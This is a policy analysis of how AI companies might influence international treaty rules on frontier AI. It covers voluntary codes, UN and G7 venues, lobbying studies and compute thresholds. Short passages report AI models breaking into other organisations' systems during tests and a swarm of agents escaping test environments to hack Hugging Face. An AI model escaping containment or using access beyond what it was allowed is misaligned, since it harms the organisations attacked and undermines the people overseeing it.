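| Who evaluates | The developer and, with two exceptions, independent evaluators | An internal team, and an external auditor chosen by the company | The developer, with independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
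| Incident reporting | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No duty to report outside the company | Signatories will strengthen existing arrangements; no deadline |
| Shutdown | The developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw a model if necessary to keep its risk acceptable under the developer's own criteria | No provision | Developers must be able to shut down models within their control; no trigger |
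| Publication | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk; fuller versions go to the AI Office | No provision | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a shared public repository |
| Sanctions | Fines under the AI Act | None | None |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three. On the same subject, they could have an enforceable duty in Europe, a general promise in Washington and a heavily qualified promise in Paris. Each company therefore has reason to prefer the text that suits it best as the basis for a treaty, and can truthfully tell negotiators that it has already accepted that text.

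### Anthropic changes its pledge to pause

In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

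The argument for the change is reasonable, because a developer that stops while its rivals continue loses ground and may barely reduce the danger. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier model of safety investment, and it supports a rule that binds all developers at once. Anthropic also made the change publicly, so outsiders could compare the old policy with the new one.

But the company could make the change alone, and the promise did not hold under competition, when a pause would have hurt the company most. The six biotechnology companies had also amended their Compact soon after it took effect. A treaty that required each developer to "publish and follow its safety framework" would have the same problem. A developer could replace its framework and still comply, so its duty would change without any state's consent.

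The EU code partly addresses this problem. A signatory must send the AI Office its framework and any update within five business days, so the regulator learns of changes quickly. The developer still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can challenge the result under the AI Act, which the developer cannot amend.

### Why governments might still want voluntary programmes

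Speed is the clearest advantage of voluntary programmes. Trump and the six companies signed the White House accord soon after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025, more than four years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. A treaty would probably take even longer because it also needs ratification.

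Voluntary programmes also let companies and governments find out what works before they make it compulsory. Trial inspections did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the external audits in the White House accord could do it for AI. Auditors might try different methods, and negotiators could then require those that found real problems. This would work only if companies published enough detail for others to learn from the audits, which the accord does not oblige them to do. The National Law Review argues that regulators know less than developers, and that a rule prescribing every safeguard could soon be out of date.

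Some agreements are also possible only because they are voluntary. The American government accepted the accord while the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in force, and a Chinese company joined the Seoul commitments without China having to ratify anything. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister supported more cooperation on risk assessment in Paris but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. She might not have signed a treaty that required a single testing method.

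These advantages must be weighed against the risk of pre-emption, which is greater than the accord's weak wording might suggest. Most of the largest American developers have joined the accord, and broad membership strengthened the pre-emptive effect in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. But there is no evidence yet that any government has dropped a treaty proposal because of the accord, and six weeks later several governments signed the Paris Call, which requests a clear regulatory framework.

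### Which words could a treaty use?

A treaty drafter would first have to turn the companies' promises into duties for states. The shutdown commitment from Paris might become: "Each Party shall require developers under its jurisdiction to maintain the means to shut down frontier models within their control, including during training and internal use." For frontier AI, this would improve on the Council of Europe's convention, but it would still not specify what level of risk requires a shutdown, who may order one, or how often a developer must test the mechanism.

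The drafter would also need to define "frontier model". The threshold of 10^25 operations is precise and already used in EU law, but training becomes more efficient, so a fixed number will eventually cover ordinary models or miss dangerous ones. The AI Act allows the Commission to adjust the threshold. A treaty could put it in an annex that the parties can amend quickly, which would give companies a reason to attend every meeting where the parties discuss it.

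The EU's reporting deadlines would be easy to copy, since a duty to report within two days means much the same in any country. The drafter would have to replace the AI Office with a national authority or an international secretariat. Otherwise a developer might report an incident only to its home state, and the countries harmed could learn of it much later. The Paris Call's public repository would help with evaluation results, but only if someone other than the developer decided which findings were "sensitive".

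A treaty could take the internal team, the external auditor and the board committee from the White House accord. "We believe each company should" would become "Each Party shall require each company to". The drafter would have to add a standard for the auditor to apply and a duty to send the results to a regulator. Without these additions, the treaty would oblige states to require an audit that a company could pass by following its own weak rules.

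The EU's method of linking a code to a law may be more useful than any single phrase. A treaty could set the main duties and let companies rely on an approved code to show that they meet them. Experts could then update the technical details without a new round of ratification. The treaty would need to specify who may propose a change to the code, who must approve it and whether companies can keep using the old version in the meantime.

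## Where could binding rules on frontier AI be drafted, and do developers have seats there?

As of December 2026, states do not appear to be formally negotiating a binding treaty on frontier AI. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. But three days earlier his envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said that the framework was "not a treaty" or regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). No committee has a mandate to draft a treaty, though drafters could borrow phrases from the Paris Call or the White House accord.

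A negotiation could begin in several places, and developers have already spoken in some of them.

| Venue | What it can do | Members | How it decides | Companies' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Pass non-binding resolutions, or give a committee a treaty mandate | 193 states | Majority vote; two thirds on important questions | Through associations such as the International Chamber of Commerce, an observer |
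| UN Security Council | Bind all UN members if it finds a threat to peace | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto from a permanent member | Three executives spoke in September |
| Guterres's proposed framework | Guide national safety rules | Open to all UN members | Not settled | Industry leaders were invited to the Bridgetown summit |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | State a common position | 32 states and the European Commission | Each government decides whether to sign | No company signatories reported |
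| US–China dialogue | Exchange views and warn of incidents | Two states | Both must agree | No seat announced |
| G7 | Coordinate policy | Seven states and the EU | Consensus | Executives joined the leaders' lunch in June |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 | 128 states | Consensus | No company role reported |

The Council of Europe's convention could also gain a protocol on frontier AI, but only after it enters into force.

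### What a majority at the UN could do

The General Assembly could open treaty talks over American objections, because it decides by vote. On 25 November its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. Russia wrote the text with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian technology site CNews. The draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states, and leaves out military uses. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

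The draft won 58% of the votes cast for or against. A treaty mandate with the same support would pass by simple majority, but it would fail if the Assembly treated it as an important question, which requires two thirds of the votes, or 91 of 136. Ratification is the bigger difficulty, because a majority could adopt rules for frontier AI that would not bind the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, unless it ratified them.

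The vote is not evidence of company influence. The largest developers would have reason to dislike a text against monopolies, but Western governments had their own reasons to vote against it. Many of them are reluctant to support any Russian resolution, and by Russia's account they mainly resisted the passages on sharing technology.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to inform governments about AI, but neither has a mandate to write a treaty. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and other participants discuss policy.

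Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. These rules prevent one developer from filling the panel with its staff, but they don't exclude company employees. Disclosure lets readers see a member's interest but doesn't remove that member from the discussion.

The panel could affect a treaty by deciding which facts negotiators start from. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that in September the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face. Developers hold most records of such incidents, so the panel may depend on them for evidence even when none of its members works for one. Chemical weapons negotiators similarly depended on manufacturers to learn what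 an inspector might see inside a plant.

The Global Dialogue first met in July. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Many of these governments probably have few AI specialists, so if treaty talks began, ready-made treaty text from developers, campaigners or other governments could appeal to them.

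### Three executives address the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI, the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke. According to a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

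France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would make AI a matter for the UN Security Council. This matters legally because the Council can impose duties on every UN member without ratification. In 2004, for example, it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain can each veto such a decision.

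The American position makes one very unlikely for now. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had rejected international control of AI in the General Assembly the day before. In November he repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred term for AI.)

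China took the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, and said that opposing these would help certain major powers preserve their lead through monopoly. Five days later a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language service. China has also started its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which Mills says had 29 signatory countries at its launch in July. China risks little by supporting UN rules while the United States opposes them. Its response to a draft that let foreign inspectors into Chinese developers' data centres would be a better test of its support.

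The three executives asked for more international cooperation than the United States would accept, so the American position is not simply a copy of theirs. But a company risks little by endorsing global standards that its government is likely to block. The briefing gave the executives access at a very high level, but there was no treaty text for them to change, and they have not yet had an opportunity to influence one.

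They also did not speak for the whole industry. According to The Brussels Times, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

### The Bridgetown summit

Two months later, the UN and Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers expected about 150 participants, in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, AI industry leaders, heads of national AI safety institutes and members of the scientific panel. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were due to attend. The programme excluded military AI, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome.

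Guterres's framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Gill said countries could use it to build their national systems. It would not create duties under international law, but if most governments accepted it, it could later become the outline of a treaty, just as the American draft of 1984 gave the chemical weapons talks their structure. Companies therefore have a reason to take part early. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but also that it needed to spread more quickly, especially in developing countries.

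The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action focused on funding, urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in developing countries' AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, demanded more of companies. She agreed that a developer should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and she wanted the power to cut off a foreign model in an emergency to be a condition of sale. A small state could write that condition into a purchase contract without a treaty, but it might lack the bargaining power to get a developer to accept it.

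Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to press for the framework. Before the summit, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) called the choice of successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, because Guterres is leaving at an important moment for global AI governance.

The UN's work on cybersecurity suggests how long such a process can take. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express opinion article by a technology policy adviser, recalls that a group of government experts first met in 2004 and agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015. The next group deadlocked, and the General Assembly then set up two rival processes, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the norms in 2021, but the permanent body that followed still produces nothing binding.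 The writer thinks the norms were useful anyway because they gave governments a common vocabulary and a habit of consulting one another.

### Coalitions that could start without everyone

Like-minded governments could also negotiate outside the UN. The likeliest group is the one behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched in September with 22 countries. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or India. The Indian Express article says the signatories raised the possibility of a global oversight body.

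These governments could choose their own decision rule and exclude companies from the negotiations. But few frontier developers are based in the signatory countries, so a treaty would have to work mainly through access to those countries' markets. Macron made a similar argument to the Bridgetown summit about the Paris Call, which by then had the support of 18 national leaders and 11 AI company leaders.

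PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries in setting rules and standards for AI. Amodei and Hassabis spoke to the heads of government at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. An unnamed source told CNBC that Amodei suggested the coalition exclude China and cooperate on controlled access to frontier models, trade in chips, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

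The evidence for Altman's support is less clear. OpenAI told reporters that he had called for an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing", and the published remarks include nothing about leaving anyone out.

The G7 lunch gave developers more direct access than any other venue, since they could put a proposal to heads of government before any official had drafted one. The proposal also suited their businesses. A few days earlier, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to shut off foreign access to its newest models on national security grounds, and an agreement among allies might reopen some of those markets. The security concerns may still be sincere, but excluding China has a drawback, because applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese open-weight models, which rules covering only Western developers would not reach.

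### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries with the most capable developers, hold separate talks with each other. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the talks and scheduled the next round for 27 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported.

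Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the meeting contained this promise. Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi only on the general need to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

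The incident channel is the most practical part of these arrangements, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident, which might include a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent, or a market crash.

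A broad definition of an escaped agent could mean more reporting duties for companies at home, since either government would normally learn of an escape from the developer that built the agent. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, which developers know better than most officials do. Developers could advise their governments on both subjects without meeting the other side. However, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports.

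### Governments held back the weapons talks

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have come closer to a treaty than any on frontier AI. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by 2026. Before the November meeting in Geneva, seven countries proposed starting them: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

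Nearly 100 states favoured a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed any commitment to one, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russian objections to the procedure forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings. On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate", the Los Angeles Times reports in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

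No company is blamed in these accounts. Arms makers may have lobbied their governments at home, but the governments want freedom to develop the weapons, which was reason enough to block a rule, and under consensus any one of them could do so. Similarly, a government that sees frontier AI as a source of military or economic power might block a rule that its own developers had accepted.

The seven countries and their supporters, who form the majority, could instead take the subject to the General Assembly or to a separate conference that decides by vote. They would get a text sooner, but probably without the main military powers.

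### What treaty proposals ask of companies

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence until it can be made safe, published a draft treaty on advanced AI. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Governments would track AI chips to check compliance and prohibit some kinds of research. Companies appear in the draft mainly as chip owners and employers of researchers, which governments would have to supervise.

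The Indian Express article proposes a less drastic plan, with several layers of rules instead of a single treaty, but includes no draft text. Countries with frontier developers would pass binding laws, states would agree on which capabilities require testing before release, and companies would have to report incidents across borders. Only the most capable systems would face international verification, based on monitoring computing power.

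The second plan would be easier for developers to accept, and it would give them more to negotiate. With a ban above a fixed number of operations, there are few technical questions to settle beyond the number and how to count. A rule based on capabilities needs a definition of each dangerous ability, a test for it and a failing score. Many of the people who can write such tests work for the companies that would have to pass them.

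## Under what conditions could AI developers shape the rules?

Developers know how to test frontier models, which would give them a way into treaty talks, but expertise has not always been enough. Six biotechnology companies knew more about modified organisms than most delegates, and governments still rejected their liability scheme. The earlier cases suggest seven conditions that make it easier for companies to change a treaty. Some help companies weaken the text, while others help them make it practical for companies to follow and governments to enforce.

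| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI in December 2026? | Rules it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful home state shares the company's aim | Firmly for American companies that oppose a treaty, weakly for those that want one | Weaker, for now |
| Companies hold the information needed to write definitions | Mostly, though public bodies are catching up | Either |
| Nobody can check compliance without the companies | Firmly for unreleased models, partly for released ones | Either, depending on whether companies expect inspections |
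| A voluntary text exists when drafting begins | Firmly | Either |
| Companies expect regulation anyway | Yes in the EU, hardly at all for a treaty | Workable |
| Companies agree among themselves | No on whether to have binding rules, possibly on details | Either |
| Drafting is closed | Unknown, since no drafting has begun | Usually weaker |

### How the conditions worked in earlier treaties

A powerful home state matters most when states decide by consensus. American drug companies hardly had to fight the biological weapons protocol, since their government had its own reasons to reject it. DeepGreen spoke from the seat of Nauru, a much less powerful state, and did not get its mining rules on time. The US government opposes global regulation of AI, so an American developer that wants no treaty can rely on the government to oppose one. A developer that wants common global standards has to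 persuade the administration or find another government to propose its text. A different administration could reverse the US position. In the ozone talks, American negotiators wanted strong limits, and DuPont's support made those limits easier to defend at home.

Companies also gain influence when officials need their help to define what a treaty covers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance about AI turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. Strawberry growers had this advantage when they supplied the cost data for their own exemptions from the methyl bromide ban. AI developers know how a model behaved during training, which safeguards failed and what a test costs to run. But governments have started to do some of the technical work themselves. In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research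 Centre released six reports on topics including computing thresholds and the use of benchmarks to judge risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Industry expertise can also improve a rule, as it did when electronics firms showed the ozone panels how to clean circuit boards without CFCs.

Developers also control some of the access needed to check compliance. Anyone can test a released AI model to some extent, but outsiders can test a model used only inside the company only if the developer or a law gives them access. Chemical manufacturers had similar control over access to their plants, but they helped design the inspections because they expected to be inspected. An AI developer that does not expect inspection could instead use its control over access to argue that inspection is impossible.

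Developers have good reason to expect inspectors in Europe, where rules published on EUR-Lex set out how the Commission opens proceedings against a provider of general-purpose models and hears its defence. They have much less reason to expect a treaty, so helping regulators in Brussels is a better use of their money than running trial inspections for one. European regulation could still lead companies that already bear its costs to want a treaty, as the prospect of domestic limits led American CFC producers to want one.

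The existence of voluntary texts is the most clearly met of the seven conditions, because negotiators could already draw on the EU code, the White House accord and the Paris Call. Earlier drafters could also have used the tobacco marketing code and the biotechnology Compact, but neither seems to have supplied any wording. The AI texts are more likely to be used because governments signed or approved all three. Their effect on a treaty would depend on which clause drafters chose. The EU's reporting deadlines would make a treaty more workable, while the Paris wording on outside testing would weaken it.

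Closed drafting is the hardest condition to predict, because a frontier AI treaty could follow either the Council of Europe's closed drafting group or the EU code's open process. A closed group is more likely if the treaty begins among a few governments, as the G7 proposals imply. Secrecy usually favours weaker rules, since outsiders cannot challenge a company's claim before it affects the text. The chemical weapons talks were an exception, because companies had no seats and still argued for wider inspections.

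### Which developers want binding rules?

AI developers disagree about whether governments should impose binding rules on them and whether AI development should slow down. Executives linked to OpenAI and Anthropic have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose one. These positions fit the companies' commercial interests fairly well. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models. Meta has released the weights of many of its models and could not recall them. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help Anthropic and OpenAI keep their lead, although it would reduce their sales too.

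Experts disagree about why some companies ask for regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* One thought that some companies sincerely believe public safety should be a priority. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays little more and its competitors have to catch up. A company can have both motives, and both would produce the same public statement. But they would lead to different requests in a negotiation, where a company that cares mainly about safety should accept a test it might fail.

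*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies probably don't seek rules to keep competitors out, and that they have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades. It predicts that an AI regulator would face at least as much pressure from lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies whose work AI threatens. The interviews give this view some support, since only three touched on using regulation against competitors, and one economist thought legal barriers irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. But both sources deal with national regulation. A treaty could also protect a company from foreign rivals, a motive the chemical and CFC producers had.

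A company's public position may not match all of its political activity. OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal legislation, while its president, Greg Brockman, joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in backing a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites the fund as an example of corporate influence. The two activities are compatible if OpenAI wants one national law and fewer state laws, but a diplomat who read only the blueprint would only partly understand what the company wants. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

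Developers may find it easier to agree on details. All of them would want inspectors to keep model weights and training methods secret, and most would prefer one set of tests to several. They could make these requests through a trade association even while disagreeing about the treaty itself. According to Wei and colleagues, officials tend to treat an association's position as the industry's consensus, although the largest members may have the most say in it.

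### Chinese developers and their government

Chinese developers operate under much closer state control. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment, so it needs officials' permission to sell. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through a government-linked industry alliance. Chinese developers rarely contradict Beijing's foreign policy in public. They almost always meet the condition of having a home state that shares their aim, but the state has more control over what that aim is.

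Chinese developers may also have influence. Officials in Beijing need developers' technical knowledge as much as officials in Washington do, and they want Chinese companies to succeed abroad. Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which would be difficult to recall or monitor under a treaty. China's negotiators would therefore have a commercial reason to seek an open-weight exemption even if no company had requested one. A dated request from a company would help to show who wanted the exemption first, but such documents seldom become public in China. The Japanese state's stake in Japan Tobacco made it similarly difficult to distinguish the company's influence from the state's own interest.

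### What the studies of AI lobbying measure

Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for signs of regulatory capture, in which public bodies come to serve the industry they regulate. They first sorted companies' behaviour into 27 "mechanisms", including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials and exaggerating what a technology can do. Twenty-five of the articles came from a pool the researchers had shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately, then settled their differences. The team recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms.

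These counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own pool but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. The researchers had built their pool from articles about regulation and capture, which probably explains much of the gap. The 3% could also be too low, because reporters do not see most private lobbying. Assigning mechanisms to articles also takes considerable judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

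An instance in this study also need not involve a change in the law. A chief executive who publicly complains about unfair rules counts as "playing victim", whether or not any official listens. Another large group concerns companies breaking or stretching existing privacy, copyright, labour and competition laws rather than helping to write new ones. The researchers say their results do not address causal effects on regulatory outcomes. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* quotes a similar caution from the team. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but that conclusion rests more on the wider literature they review than on the 249 instances.

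Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews are better evidence of how companies try to persuade officials. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by warning that regulation would help China win the AI race. Companies also steer discussions towards engineering details, which they know better than the other participants do. Most interviewees feared that regulation would be too weak or would never be adopted.

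Yet most of them did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so heavy lobbying alone does not qualify. They note that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. According to one interviewee, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. These figures measure access, but they don't measure what anyone said in the meetings or what happened afterwards.

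California's SB 1047 is a clearer example of a change in wording. The state legislature considered the bill in 2024, and it would have required safety precautions for expensive models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI opposed it. In July Anthropic asked for amendments, including removing a planned state agency and further limiting lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. Legislators made several of these changes in August, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it in September. The first three questions of the influence test have fairly clear answers here, because the request has a date, it reached the legislators, and the text changed. But other critics had made similar objections, so Anthropic's request may not have been decisive. One state's lawmakers can also amend a bill far more easily than dozens of governments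 can amend a treaty.

### What companies wanted from the EU AI Act

In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3, then one of its main models, was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that TIME published the following year. It wanted the strictest duties to depend on how a customer used the model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk uses, but it also gives their developers duties that the Commission's first proposal of 2021 did not contain.

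Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who co-founded Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the developers of foundation models in place of binding duties. The European Parliament resisted, and the final Act contains binding duties, though it exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

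Mistral's contact with its home government is well established, and for a time the government's position matched the company's. The fourth question is harder to answer, because France wanted a successful AI industry of its own and could have reached the same position without a former minister's advice. An interviewee also told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold for the most advanced models and to widen the open-source exemption. The adopted text has both a threshold and an exemption, but their presence doesn't show where the drafters would have set them without lobbying.

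None of this evidence proves that a company changed the text of a treaty. The researchers studied national and EU policy, and neither group compared successive treaty drafts with companies' requests. Lobbying could still affect a treaty indirectly, because the EU will apply the Council of Europe's convention to private companies through the AI Act. If lobbying narrows the Act, it also narrows what the convention requires of companies in Europe, without changing the wording of the convention's Article 3.

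### One treaty clause with three thresholds

Suppose again that a draft treaty requires independent testing of every AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations. One group of states proposes raising the threshold to 10^26, and another proposes covering any model that passes a capability test instead. Data from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, show roughly what each version would cover. Its list of models above 10^25 stops in mid-2025, so the numbers for the first two versions are minimums. For the third, suppose the test requires a score of at least 160 on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, a threshold invented for this example.

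| Wording | Models and companies covered | Who could supply the figures | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | 33 models from 12 companies; 22 more models in doubt | Developers; cloud companies in part; outside estimates | Large companies, which can most easily afford the tests |
| More than 10^26 operations | 3 models from 2 companies, one of them uncertain; 8 models with no figure | The same | Mistral, Chinese developers and companies that disclose little |
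| A score of at least 160 | At least 2 models from 2 companies by June 2026 | Independent testers for released models; developers for internal ones | Companies that help to write the test; developers of large but less capable models |

At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the treaty covers 33 models from a varied group of 12 companies. Seven of the companies are American and account for 26 of the models. Three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), one is French (Mistral) and one is the Saudi oil company Aramco. One of the American companies, Inflection, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-3 would both need independent testing, although Grok-3 used about 22 times as much computation. If a test costs both developers the same, it takes a larger share of Mistral's budget because Mistral is smaller.

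The group will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. A regulator with 20 staff cannot examine 300 models closely, so states would have good reasons to want a higher threshold even if no company asked for one.

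Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations excludes most of the known models. Grok-3 remains, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, as does Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may qualify at 1.5 × 10^26, but that estimate is speculative and the true figure could be below the threshold. The largest Chinese model on the list, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, used about 3.6 × 10^25. On these figures, China could accept the higher threshold without any of its known models needing a test, and American negotiators would probably notice that.

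The actual number of models above 10^26 is almost certainly larger by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. These projections are based on past trends in investment and model releases, and they count only publicly known, notable models. They suggest that changing the threshold to 10^26 would relieve regulators for a few years before the same problem returned.

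### Who could supply the numbers?

Developers have the best figures on training compute, but the largest developers publish few of them. Of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, nine have what Epoch AI calls a high-precision estimate. None of the nine comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which together made 19 of the 33. Eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical estimate, and some of them could be above 10^26. A company that discloses nothing would therefore find it easier than Meta to dispute that the rules cover it, because Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 for outsiders to calculate the model's training compute.

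When a developer discloses too little information, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training computation from its benchmark scores. On models whose true figures it knew, the method was off by an average factor of 2.2. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A treaty body that relied on this estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold. Epoch AI says the least certain entries in its wider database may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Such estimates are good enough to show a trend or help a regulator decide which company to question, but they would be a poor basis for a legal penalty.

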